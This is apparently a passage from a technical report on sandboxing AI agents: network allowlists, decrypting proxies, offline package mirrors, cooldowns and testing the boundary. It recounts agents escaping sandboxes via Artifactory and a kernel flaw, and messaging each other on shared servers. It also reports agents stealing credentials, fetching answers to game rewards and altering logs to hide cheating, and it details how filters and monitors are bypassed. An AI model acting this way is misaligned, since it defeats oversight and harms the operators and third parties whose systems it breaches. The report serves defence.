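When something was blocked, the agents rarely gave up and more often ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions. Davidovich and colleagues also ran one model 100 times under each of two policies on two selected tasks, and found that the strictest policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run. In almost all cases, the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source or finding substitute data.

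### Blocked actions are not violations

*Permission Denied* counts blocked actions, which are weak evidence of whether an agent would knowingly break a rule, because the agents learned of each restriction only from an error message. Of 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, 675 had at least one blocked action.

Network refusals made up about 90% of the 5,800 blocked actions. Agents that hit the network filter at least once hit it 10.5 times on average. About 62% of the refused requests went to a destination that the filter had already refused in the same run. Some of these repeats were probably automatic, since package installers often retry failed downloads. Davidovich and colleagues could not distinguish automatic retries from deliberate attempts.

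An operator who monitors refused requests should therefore expect many of them to be harmless. The study measured the policy's drawbacks but did not test how well it would stop an attack.

The researchers' own solutions to the tasks show one limit of the allowlist. With Hugging Face blocked, they obtained identical model files through permitted domains, from Amazon's cloud storage in one task and from copies on GitHub in another. Such alternatives help keep agents productive, but they also mean that blocking the host that publishes particular material, such as the answers to a test, is not enough to keep it away from an agent.

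### AgentBouncer's decisions on each request

AgentBouncer (November 2026) uses a language model to judge an agent's actions instead of relying on a fixed list. It blocks every direct connection from the agent's tools to the outside, so all web traffic has to go through its decrypting proxy.

For each request, the program first checks whether the model has already decided on the same request during the task, and whether a fixed profile of 60 permitted kinds of access covers it. An earlier approval may also apply to everything under the same address prefix. If none of these gives an answer, the program asks the model, which refuses anything unsafe. The less clearly the task needs a request, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe.

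These shortcuts make the method practical. Tasks without an attack averaged 28,167 decisions, mostly about files, of which the model made only 7.8. Joos and Pradel calculate that using the model for every decision would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

Comparing AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, shows the value of reading requests. AgentSentinel also uses a language model to check an agent's actions, but the model does not receive the full web address or the body of a request. In 100 attacks over the network, AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer did so twice. The two systems differ in other ways, so access to the full request may not explain the whole gap. In one attack, AgentBouncer's model usually allowed a program to read a configuration file, which was harmless in itself, but rejected every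 attempt to post the contents to an unrelated server.

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without its model, so that it refused everything outside the fixed profile. This stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent solved 8% of its normal tasks instead of 73%. That was mainly because the profile did not let the agent write to the project's files, so the result is weak evidence about network allowlists. With the model switched on, AgentBouncer wrongly blocked something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, and only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result.

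Address prefixes suit package downloads because one approval can cover a registry's whole download path, but later requests under that prefix do not reach the model. For connections that do not use web requests, the model receives only the host and port, much like a host-name filter.

### Avalon-M1's ordered rules

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning, 2026) describes a filter that uses only fixed rules. The company trained a model in 147 environments to work in groups of up to nine agents. The agents kept finding ways to get rewards without doing the work, and some of those ways used the network.

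In one set of programming tasks, the correct solution was still in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers could not cut off the network for every task, because some tasks had to download code and install dependencies during setup.

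Each sandbox has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. The list then includes presets for common registries, including PyPI, npm, Ubuntu packages, Go modules and Rust crates, and ends by denying all other requests. The proxy decrypts the traffic to apply the rules.

The specific rules have to come before the presets because a registry can contain the answer to the agent's task. In Go tasks, the public module proxy also served later versions of the project the agent was supposed to fix, so a rule denying the project and its copies had to come before the preset that permitted Go modules. In machine-learning tasks, the rules permitted packages and models but denied datasets. An operator can use the same ordering to block a known malicious package on an otherwise open registry.

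A sandbox can have different network policies for setup and for the agent's work. The environment installs what it needs under a broader policy, then switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. The proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy before the switch is complete, since a connection left over from setup could otherwise keep its wider access. Vercel also lets customers change the policy of a running sandbox, for example from full internet access during installation to none afterwards.

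Zarov and colleagues describe this filter but do not measure how many leaks it stopped, so its results cannot be compared with AgentBouncer's. Its rules are more predictable because they don't rely on a model that could be persuaded to ignore them. But someone has to know in advance what each task needs and where the forbidden material might be, and the company had to write some of its rules for individual projects.

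### The certificate flaw in Vercel Sandbox

An approved server can pass data on even when the filter works as designed. On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that it involves how servers check digital certificates, the files that prove a machine's identity. AIR showed that such a check could make an approved server contact a machine outside the allowlist and pass it data from the sandbox.

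The sandbox never connected directly to the forbidden machine, so the filter had no connection to block. This is another case of indirect access through an approved server, but that server did not have to be a proxy or a package server.

Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. It did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR knew of no attacks that had used the flaw but could not rule them out. Until a fix exists, customers can keep secrets out of the sandbox and shorten their allowlists, since each approved server might pass data on.

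In August, Vercel had offered hackers a share of $1 million, with up to $50,000 for each vulnerability, for escaping its sandbox or defeating its firewall, according to The Stack. AIR believes the flaw had existed for a long time, so it was probably there during the competition. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* had warned that one overlooked path is enough to get past a network boundary. Its examples include an empty allowlist that permits everything, and a host name that the policy check and the proxy interpret differently.

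### Broken tools and certificates

Filters break some legitimate tools. Anthropic warns that some package managers, such as Bun, do not work properly with the security proxy of Claude Code on the web. The service's GitHub proxy also blocks release files from projects that the user has not attached to the session, which can stop a setup script. A rule that permits only GET and HEAD requests will usually block dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository, because Git uses POST requests when it fetches code over the web.

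Clear refusals make these failures less disruptive. In *Permission Denied*, the proxy gave agents a bare error, and they often kept trying. Avalon-M1's proxy states the reason, so tools fail at once instead of waiting. AgentBouncer reports its refusals to the agent. Copilot's firewall adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a developer can decide whether to add the address to the allowlist. None of these studies tested whether an explanation reduces an agent's attempts to get around the block, and it could also help an agent determined to get out.

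Decryption requires the operator to install the proxy's certificate. Some programs use their own list of trusted certificates instead of the operating system's, so the operator may have to add the certificate in several places. Other programs accept only one specific certificate and will not work through a decrypting proxy. The operator can exempt the hosts these programs connect to from decryption, but the proxy can then filter those hosts only by name.

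### Rules that need upkeep

OpenAI provides preset allowlists because, it says, finding the right domains may take some trial and error. Presets can go out of date. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's still include rubyforge.org, a Ruby hosting site that closed in 2014. A vendor can also add a host to its preset that a particular customer would not have chosen.

Large companies also have to keep many projects consistent. Since April 2026, a company can set Copilot's firewall for all its projects and stop them from adding their own allowlist entries (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each project still uses its own settings. Anthropic lets administrators offer a shared environment with its own allowlist, but they cannot impose one list on every member's environments.

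NemoClaw asks a person to approve each new destination, so the operator does not have to predict them all. This approach works less well for an agent that installs packages all day, because users tend to approve nearly every prompt.

### The proxy as a target

A decrypting proxy can read every password and access key that passes through it, and it has to process whatever an agent sends. A flaw in the proxy could therefore expose more than the sandbox contains, as flaws in registry proxies have shown. The private key behind its certificate needs particular protection, because anyone who obtains it could impersonate any website to the sandboxes that trust the proxy. For the same reason, an operator should not use one key for both developers' computers and agents.

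The three research designs protect their proxies in different ways. *Permission Denied* ran the proxy inside the sandbox under an administrator account that the agent could not use. That is enough for a performance test but would fail against an agent that gained administrator rights. AgentBouncer runs the agent's tools in a separate container. Avalon-M1's agents start with administrator rights in their sandboxes, so Zarov and colleagues enforce the network rules entirely outside the sandbox. OpenAI's outside firewall also held against the agent that had taken over its virtual machine.

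Attackers can also mislead a language model that judges requests. AgentBouncer's model does not receive the output of the agent's tools, which removes one source of hostile text, but it does receive the user's task. When attackers had put instructions in the task, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.1% when they had not. Joos and Pradel found that most of the additional successes were actions not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

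## Installing packages without a live internet connection

Every filter leaves a live internet connection that an agent can attack. Operators can remove that connection by fetching packages before the agent needs them.

### How an offline mirror differs from a registry proxy

When an agent requests a package that a registry proxy hasn't stored, the proxy tries to fetch it from the internet. An offline mirror has no route to the internet, so the same request fails. New packages reach the mirror through a separate process that the agent can neither start nor change. For example, a machine with internet access downloads the approved packages, checks them and copies them to the mirror.

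The server software can be the same in both cases. But an offline server needs a firewall outside it to block its outbound traffic, because an agent that becomes administrator can turn off the offline setting in software such as Artifactory.

The separate process also needs its own rules about what to bring in, because if it automatically fetches whatever agents ask for, it works as a slower registry proxy.

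### Five designs, from a curated mirror to a hermetic build

The table lists the designs in rising order of isolation.

| Design | Who fetches | When the connection closes | What the agent can still contact | If it needs a new dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated mirror | A copying job | After each update | The mirror | Installation fails until someone adds the package |
| Dated snapshot | A copying job | When the snapshot is complete | The snapshot server | Installation fails unless the snapshot has it |
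| Fetch first, then work offline | The package manager | Before any package code runs | Nothing | Someone has to run another fetch |
| Packages built into the image | The job that builds the image | Before the sandbox exists | Nothing | Someone has to rebuild the image |
| Hermetic build | The build tool, from a declared list | Before the build step starts | Nothing from inside a build step | The build fails until someone declares the package |

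**A curated mirror** holds only packages the operator has chosen. The operator also has to include all their dependencies, and a single npm package can have dozens.

**A dated snapshot** preserves a registry, or a large part of one, as it stood on a particular day. Agents can choose from far more packages than a curated mirror offers, and repeating an installation a month later gives the same versions. But the snapshot doesn't receive security fixes, so the operator has to replace it regularly.

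**Fetching first** works well when a lockfile lists every dependency. Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users compile most software themselves, has a fetch-only command. Gentoo's *Ebuild phase functions* says this command should cover all the network access an installation needs, except for packages built from the latest source in a repository.

**Building packages into the image** means downloading them before the sandbox starts, usually on another machine. Every sandbox started from that image has the packages on its disk.

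A **hermetic build** uses only inputs declared and fetched in advance. *Install script allowlists* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Nix and Guix, two package managers designed for repeatable builds, run each build step as an unprivileged user without network access. Download steps can use the network, but their output must match a hash declared beforehand. Bazel's build steps likewise can access only the files declared in their rules.

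These restrictions apply to the build, not to the agent that starts it. A hermetic build doesn't remove the agent's own internet connection, so an operator has to combine it with one of the other designs. A 2024 flaw also let code get around the sandbox in Nix and Guix through the download exception. Nesbitt quotes a Nix advisory from that year, according to which the sandbox "is not primarily intended as a security mechanism".

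Some ordinary tasks fail in a hermetic build. Broda's *build phases* notes that Nix skips a package's tests by default, partly because some need a network or a running service that the sandbox lacks.

### Homebrew 7.0 and other package managers

Fetching packages before an offline install is safe only if the fetch runs none of their code. According to Nesbitt, almost no common package manager fully separates downloading a package from running its code.

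According to Nesbitt's survey of package managers, Homebrew 7.0.0 separates fetching packages from installing them. The fetch phase has network access and can write to the cache. The install phase runs offline and can only read the cache, so a package's install code cannot send data out or alter files that a later installation will use. *Homebrew 7.0.0 is out, here's what changed for security* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the migration was still in progress at release.

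By default, builds in Homebrew 7.0.0 also cannot read the user's home directory or any credentials stored there. Homebrew is replacing install hooks, which can contain any Ruby code, with a fixed set of declared steps. Third-party packages have until December 11, 2027 to switch (McQuaid, 2026, *7.0.0*).

The fetch phase still needs protection. Homebrew's recent security advisories include redirect flaws that could send secret headers to another host or lead to server-side request forgery. Homebrew rated these flaws low severity and fixed them before version 7.0.0, but a fetcher with a similar flaw could give an agent indirect access. An operator should therefore run the fetch outside the agent's sandbox and let it contact only the registries.

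Nesbitt found few package managers that confine package code by default, and their protection often depends on the operating system. The OCaml package manager opam runs without a sandbox on Windows. Swift's package manager confines packages on macOS but not on Linux, which most containers run. Homebrew added a Linux sandbox in June 2026 and by July had replaced it with one that works inside ordinary Docker containers.

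Running a package manager inside an agent's sandbox can nest one sandbox inside another, which Homebrew now supports on macOS. With other package managers, operators can get much of the same protection by downloading everything, then disconnecting the container from the network before installation.

### Mirrors and images in Reflection's Beam sandboxes

Reflection, an AI company, combined several of these designs when it trained Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week training run with more than 100 million attempts at tasks, an average of over 40 a second. Even if only some of these attempts installed packages, direct downloads could have put a heavy load on public registries. Reflection's stated reasons for restricting access include request volume, harmful agent behavior and cheating on tasks.

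Many dependencies were already in the images. Reflection put the operating system and programming tools in shared layers and added each task's own dependencies and files on top. Machines kept copies of the shared layers, so they had less to download for each new sandbox.

Some tasks needed additional containers, for example to run a service that the agent could use but not change. Reflection supplied the images for these containers as read-only storage from the host machine, so each sandbox could get them without a network connection or registry credentials.

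Packages that were not in the image came through a component outside the agent's control, which received all of the sandbox's traffic and forwarded only what the policy allowed. The policy could redirect a registry request to an internal mirror or a chosen snapshot, so the agent could receive packages as they were on a particular date without any change to the address its package manager used.

Traffic that the policy allowed then went through a shared service, which cached responses and logged each request under the sandbox that sent it. Reflection writes that mirrors and caching reduce its dependence on outside services, "although some traffic still reaches them", but doesn't say how much traffic. Beam's sandboxes therefore had fewer live connections than a sandbox that relies on a registry proxy, but the shared service still had an outside connection that a flaw might expose.

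### Lockfiles with hashes

Lockfiles matter more when fetching and installing happen at different times or on different machines. The fetch job can download exactly the files listed in the lockfile, and the offline installer can check that they haven't changed since.

Several package managers made these checks stricter in 2026. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package manager trends* that pnpm now stops if a file does not match its recorded hash, and rejects lockfile entries that have no hash. The Python tool uv refuses sources that offer only MD5, a hash function for which attackers can produce two files with the same hash.

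A lockfile can record the hash of a malicious file, so an operator can let agents propose changes to the lockfile but have a separate job check those changes before fetching anything.

### Disabled install scripts

In npm, approval of a package's install script covers one exact version by default, so a hijacked later release needs new approval. Since version 11, pnpm fails the installation by default if an unapproved package has an install script. Deno, another JavaScript tool, has never run these scripts without approval.

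Python's and Rust's package managers offer less control. Nesbitt notes that pip has no allowlist for packages that run code during installation, although a user requested in 2012 that pip stop running arbitrary code from the internet. Users can accept only prebuilt packages, but until pip 25.0 fixed the flaw, a malicious prebuilt package could overwrite parts of pip and run code anyway. Rust's package manager, Cargo, gives users no way to disable a dependency's build script. Go, by contrast, compiles downloaded modules without running their code.

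Disconnecting from the network before installation helps most where users cannot turn off install scripts. If an npm package's install script downloads a ready-made program, the operator has to fetch that program in advance or find a package that includes it.

### A seven-day wait, worked through

Lockfiles and script controls do little to identify a malicious new release. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the package manager or server ignore versions younger than a set age, on the assumption that someone will discover a bad release in the meantime.

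Suppose an operator makes its agents wait seven days before installing a new package version. An attacker publishes a malicious version at 9:00 on a Monday, and the registry removes it at 10:00. The agents could not have installed it until 9:00 the following Monday, so they use the previous version throughout.

If the release at 9:00 is an urgent security fix, the agents will keep installing the vulnerable version for seven days, until the following Monday, unless someone grants an exception. Attackers may learn about the flaw from the fix during that week.

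A mirror can add to the delay. If it copies packages once a week and skips versions less than seven days old, a fix can take up to 14 days to arrive. Getting the fix sooner requires both permission to skip the wait and an extra copying run.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) compares that wait with how long malicious versions stayed online in five 2026 attacks.

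| Package | Date | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| axios | March 31 | About 3 hours |
| lightning | April 30 | 42 minutes |
| TanStack packages | May 11 | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| keyv | August 4 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM | October 21 | 1 hour 43 minutes |

In the axios case, a security company recorded the first infection 89 seconds after publication, so fast removal alone could not protect everyone. A one-day wait would have excluded all five attacks and delayed security fixes by six fewer days than a seven-day wait. The longer wait allows for attacks that take longer to discover. Jurković chose cases with a well-documented timeline, which probably favors attacks that were caught quickly. Even a seven-day wait would not have stopped the malicious copy of the Go database module, which stayed on Google's mirror for more than three years.

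Default waiting periods differ between tools. pnpm 11 waits one day. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the example of the packages chalk and debug, whose malicious versions were online for about two hours in September 2025. These two and about a dozen other packages hijacked in the same attack had over 2 billion downloads a week in total.

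Earlier research gives reasons both to update promptly and to wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2015 study that linked outdated dependencies to security risk and a 2021 study of developers returning to older versions after problematic releases. Waiting to update can avoid some of these rollbacks even when no attacker is involved.

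### Exceptions and missing publication dates

Dependabot exempts security updates from its wait. Nesbitt reports that Renovate, a similar tool, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, can also lift the wait when someone publishes a security advisory. Relying on an advisory is safer than trusting the release's own description, since an attacker could call a malicious version a security fix. But a fix that has no advisory yet is still delayed.

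An exception to the waiting period can also last longer than the user intended. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026) shows that once a user forces Cargo to accept a new version, the lockfile records it and later builds install it without an error. Reviewers therefore have to check the lockfile for recently published versions, as well as checking the waiting-period setting.

The wait also works only if the publisher cannot choose the publication time. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) explains that this requirement delayed the feature in Composer, the PHP package manager. Composer's existing timestamp could come from information the publisher controlled, so an attacker could have made a new release look old. A related problem arises when someone adds a file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

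Mirrors can accidentally disable the waiting period for new package versions. Bundler, Ruby's dependency manager, reads a version's publication time from the registry. If a private or older server does not supply one, Bundler treats the version as old enough to install (Shibata, 2026, *Cool down before you install*). An operator who copies packages to a mirror should therefore copy their publication times too, or apply the waiting period before copying.

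Enforcing the wait on the server also covers cases that a project's own setting can miss. That setting does not protect a forgotten build file elsewhere, older tools may ignore it, and an agent that can edit the project might change it. Jurković's company enforces the wait in a registry proxy, which blocks versions that are too new even if a lockfile specifies them.

### The case for no outbound path

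OpenHands, which sells software for running coding agents, argues in *Agent Sandboxing* that the safest design gives agents no outbound path, even through a proxy. It recommends a private registry holding only the necessary packages, simulated versions of outside services, and a firewall that drops all other traffic. OpenHands says that if the registry is compromised or unavailable, the agent fails but does not escape.

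The vendor has an interest in this conclusion because its enterprise product runs inside the customer's own network. It also recommends Nexus and Artifactory, the software that OpenAI's agents exploited. Both can fetch packages on request, so a customer who installs either without the firewall would recreate much of OpenAI's setup.

The OpenHands post follows OpenAI's first account of the incident, but its main argument is still sound. The later finding that Artifactory itself had relayed the agents' requests strengthens the case for disconnecting the package server. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its high-risk research workloads.

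The objection to removing the live connection is that agents then fail at ordinary work. Reflection writes that agents need network access to install dependencies and interact with services. A developer may ask an agent to try a library that nobody has copied for offline use, or to fix code that depends on a live service. The operator can simulate known services, but somebody has to keep the simulations current, and OpenHands acknowledges that this upkeep is a real burden.

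Missing files can create a security problem too. OpenAI's agents first tried to misuse Artifactory in May because they could not get the files they needed for ordinary tasks. An offline server would have kept those agents off the internet, but they would still have had a reason to attack the server.

InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* reports that GitLab, which hosts code and sells an agent platform, treats every service a sandbox can reach as something the agent may attack. InfoQ concludes that operators should keep network access to a minimum and combine sandboxes with other controls. This is a more moderate position, since it allows a live connection when a task needs one.

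### What published measurements show about the cost

There is little published data to settle this argument. The closest test is *Permission Denied*, in which network restrictions alone made only one task impossible. But the agents could still download from the main package registries, so the test did not measure how they would perform with an offline mirror.

Jurković provides a small amount of data on how often a waiting period for new versions blocks downloads. In its first 12 days, the company's proxy refused 71 downloads, about six a day, because the versions were too new. Those that Jurković checked were normal releases of common tools. The count does not measure how much time anyone lost, and often the developer can simply use last week's version.

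Beam's report doesn't compare success rates with and without network access, and OpenHands gives no measurements. The share of tasks that fail without a connection probably depends mostly on the kind of work. An image can include every dependency for a fixed set of training tasks, but an agent that maintains many changing projects will often need new packages. An operator can estimate the share by running a sample of real tasks with and without the connection and counting the failures caused by missing packages.

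### Hostile code, server flaws and shared storage

A snapshot includes any malware that was in the registry at the time of copying. In the seven-day example, a snapshot taken at 9:30 on Monday would preserve the malicious version after the registry had removed it. An operator can reduce this risk by holding each snapshot for a week, then deleting any versions the registry has since removed before giving agents access. The operator also has to keep checking for later removals.

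Without a network connection, malicious code in a sandbox cannot send secrets out directly, but it can alter the project the agent is working on. The damage may then occur when a developer or build machine runs the altered project. Nesbitt points out that even when package code is confined, someone still has to check its output.

Mirror software can also have flaws. In 14 of the 16 weeks that Nesbitt reviewed in 2026, at least one package tool or related program fixed a flaw that could let files escape their intended folder. An agent that exploits a flaw in a disconnected mirror may be able to change packages that other agents install, though it does not gain internet access. An operator can avoid much of the complicated code in a full package server by serving a finished snapshot as plain files from a simple web server.

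Agents can still communicate through a package mirror that is disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's agents needed no internet connection to leave messages for one another in Artifactory. An operator can prevent this by making the mirror's storage read-only, even for the server program, and replacing the whole copy for each update. The operator can give each agent that needs to save build results its own separate storage.

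## Testing and monitoring the network boundary

Disconnecting the package server does not close a sandbox if another service can still reach the internet, or if someone reopens the connection by mistake. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, neither the company nor its contractor knew that the machines were online. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

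### An inventory of reachable services

The operator starts with a list of everything the sandbox can contact, directly or through other machines. Each entry needs a test that attempts something the boundary should block. For a coding agent with an offline package mirror, part of the list might look like this.

| Service | What the agent needs | What the service can contact | What must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
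| Package mirror | Downloads | Nothing outside | Fetching a package the mirror lacks, or saving a file |
| Name lookup server | A few internal names | Nothing outside | Looking up a public name |
| Connection to the model | Prompts and replies | The model provider | Using another customer's account |
| Build cache | Stored results | Nothing outside | Writing to the main cache |
| Cloud control service | Nothing | The company's whole cloud account | Any connection |

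Entries like the last one are easy to forget because the agent has no use for them. OpenAI now treats cloud infrastructure, private network links and shared services as possible ways out. Duplicate servers also belong in the inventory. OpenAI's timeline records agents exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server on June 17, so an inventory that listed only the first would have missed that channel.

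Agents can also make an inventory out of date. On July 19, agents that had obtained OpenAI's cloud credentials created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of the container system to incoming connections. OpenAI has since added controls that prevent anyone from creating public load balancers there.

Records of which tests were online can also be wrong. Anthropic says its July review missed one incident because an AI-assisted search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched more widely, first flagging 9.2 million transcripts that contained traces such as public web addresses and then having Claude review them.

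### Checks before a run and after each change

Before each run, a program inside the sandbox should attempt every forbidden action on the list and confirm that it fails, much as the probes in *Permission Denied* did. It should also confirm that permitted actions work, because a sandbox with a broken network would pass all the other tests. A request may get out even when the program receives an error message, so the operator can place a test server outside the boundary and check whether any requests reach it.

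If a check fails or does not finish, the software that schedules runs should not start the agent. Leaving the decision to a person is riskier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

A fixed set of checks covers only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the model look for weaknesses first. The model examines the sandbox's configuration and tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks these organizations to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents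 often look for other routes when a target is offline.

The result of a passed check soon goes out of date. OpenAI points out that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. The operator should repeat the checks after any change to the firewall, the package server, the sandbox image or the agents' credentials. Scheduled checks are also necessary, because another team may change a shared service without telling anyone. If a scheduled check fails, the operator has to stop current runs as well as block new ones.

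### How 20,000 runs change a small risk

Suppose there are 20,000 independent runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping the sandbox. The chance that every run stays inside is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one escape. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable escape rate for a real sandbox.

| Number of runs | At 1 in 10,000 per run | At 1 in 1,000,000 per run |
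|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

To keep the total risk over 20,000 runs below 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 1 in 2 million per run. For a training run like Beam's, with 100 million attempts, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10 billion per attempt.

If agents escape in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs would show no escape about 90% of the time. An operator would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. The trial runs would also have to resemble the real ones in tasks, models and time limits.

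Real runs are rarely independent. In Anthropic's July review, agents broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But in four of those six, they attacked the same company in the same test scenario, so those four had a common cause.

A flaw shared by many runs can make escapes less frequent but let more runs out when they happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a sandbox has a certain flaw, and each run has a 1% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The average risk per run is 1 in 10,000. Over 20,000 runs, the chance of any escape is only about 1%, but if the flaw exists, about 200 runs will escape.

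More agents escape when they can share discoveries. With 20,000 independent runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape, an operator should expect two escapes on average. If one agent escapes halfway through and leaves instructions on a shared server, and 5% of the remaining 10,000 runs follow them, about 500 more will escape. Agents can also share incomplete findings, so a group may find a route that none of its members would have found alone. In that case, the chance of at least one escape is higher than the 86% for independent runs.

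Giving each run its own storage reduces the risk even if it doesn't fix any flaws, but training can still spread a discovery that earned a reward.

### When two controls count as one

Layers of defence reduce risk a great deal if they fail independently. Two controls that each fail in 1 of 100 attacks would then both fail in 1 of 10,000. If the same flaw defeats both, they fail together in 1 of 100.

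A package server may have a list of permitted registries and a login system that limits what agents can change. An agent that becomes administrator can rewrite the list and give itself any permission, so these two controls count as one layer. A firewall on another machine is a second layer, provided that the package server holds no credentials for it. The operator can test two controls for independence by asking whether a single stolen password, software flaw or wrong setting would disable both.

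It is easy to overlook that containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape an Artifactory container and take over the host machine. Running several containers on one machine gives no more protection against such a flaw than running one.

An operator should send monitoring logs to a place where neither the agent nor an administrator of the package server can change or delete them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from automated graders, though none of the attempts it found changed the logs that the graders and monitors used.

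Anthropic concluded after its July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal, spread across prevention, detection and damage limitation.

### OpenAI's plan after the July incident

OpenAI's August report describes a new design for its research systems. Part of the design was still in development at the time. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster, the larger group of machines. An agent that takes over its sandbox would still face the cluster's controls.

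OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines and monitoring approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. It also plans decoy tripwires. A fake password can serve as one, because no legitimate job has a reason to use it and any use is therefore suspicious. Automated probers will regularly test whether the controls still work, and OpenAI wants its own models to attack the research environment continuously.

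**Reading the agents' reasoning.** OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the test continue after an alert.

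OpenAI is building tools to halt runs across the company by type of workload, agent or test. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

A 30-minute limit for sending notifications can be too long, because these agents work quickly. According to OpenAI's timeline, one of them uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on July 11. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server disclosed internal configuration, and by 05:04 its credentials were on the agents' message board. If the upload had been the first thing the monitor flagged, a notification sent at the 30-minute limit would have gone out at 05:05, after the credentials were posted. It is safer to block clearly forbidden actions automatically and have people review the uncertain cases.

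OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been much earlier than the actual response, which began eight days after the breach. But agents had been on the internet for over three days before the breach, so the page could still have come after they got out.

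The claim is also retrospective. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it assessed the system, and had used that knowledge to improve its searches for this kind of behavior. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same period, which affects how quickly staff respond to a real one. The result also does not show how well the monitor would detect a different route, or an agent whose written reasoning did not reveal its plan.

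### An untested reference design for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for agents that run on and help manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent decides to do. Training and instructions may make bad behavior less likely, but the controls must not depend on them.

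Each agent has its own identity and as few permissions as possible. The code it writes runs in a short-lived sandbox with no credentials and stronger isolation than an ordinary container. Network rules block all traffic in both directions by default, with exceptions that let the agent contact only DNS, a gateway that checks its requests, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider.

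The sandboxes that run the code normally have no outside connection. If a task needs the internet, the traffic has to go through an inspecting proxy, and a person has to approve it.

The agent has no direct route to the server that controls Kubernetes. It sends each request through the gateway to separate tools, which hold the credentials. The control server also enforces some rules itself, such as a ban on agents deleting running applications. Those rules still apply if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway.

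Podala Narasimha compares the design's controls with ten classes of threat and works through four hypothetical attacks, but did not test the design. The paper therefore has no measurements of how many attacks would succeed or how much the controls would slow the agents down.

The design also assumes that the kernel, the gateway and the Kubernetes control system are secure. This is a substantial assumption, because OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw and gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. The permitted name lookups also need restrictions, because data can leave through them. The example network rule would need a further exception for a coding agent that installs packages.

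### Anthropic's restrictions from July to October

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found signs of internet access. Before restarting them, it deployed a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute target for notifying staff. Anthropic has not published how many attempts the classifier misses.

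Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and asked unreleased models to break out of them. Its monitors searched recent test transcripts and found configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

Anthropic says it modified the classifier for use in training, because a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. It paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

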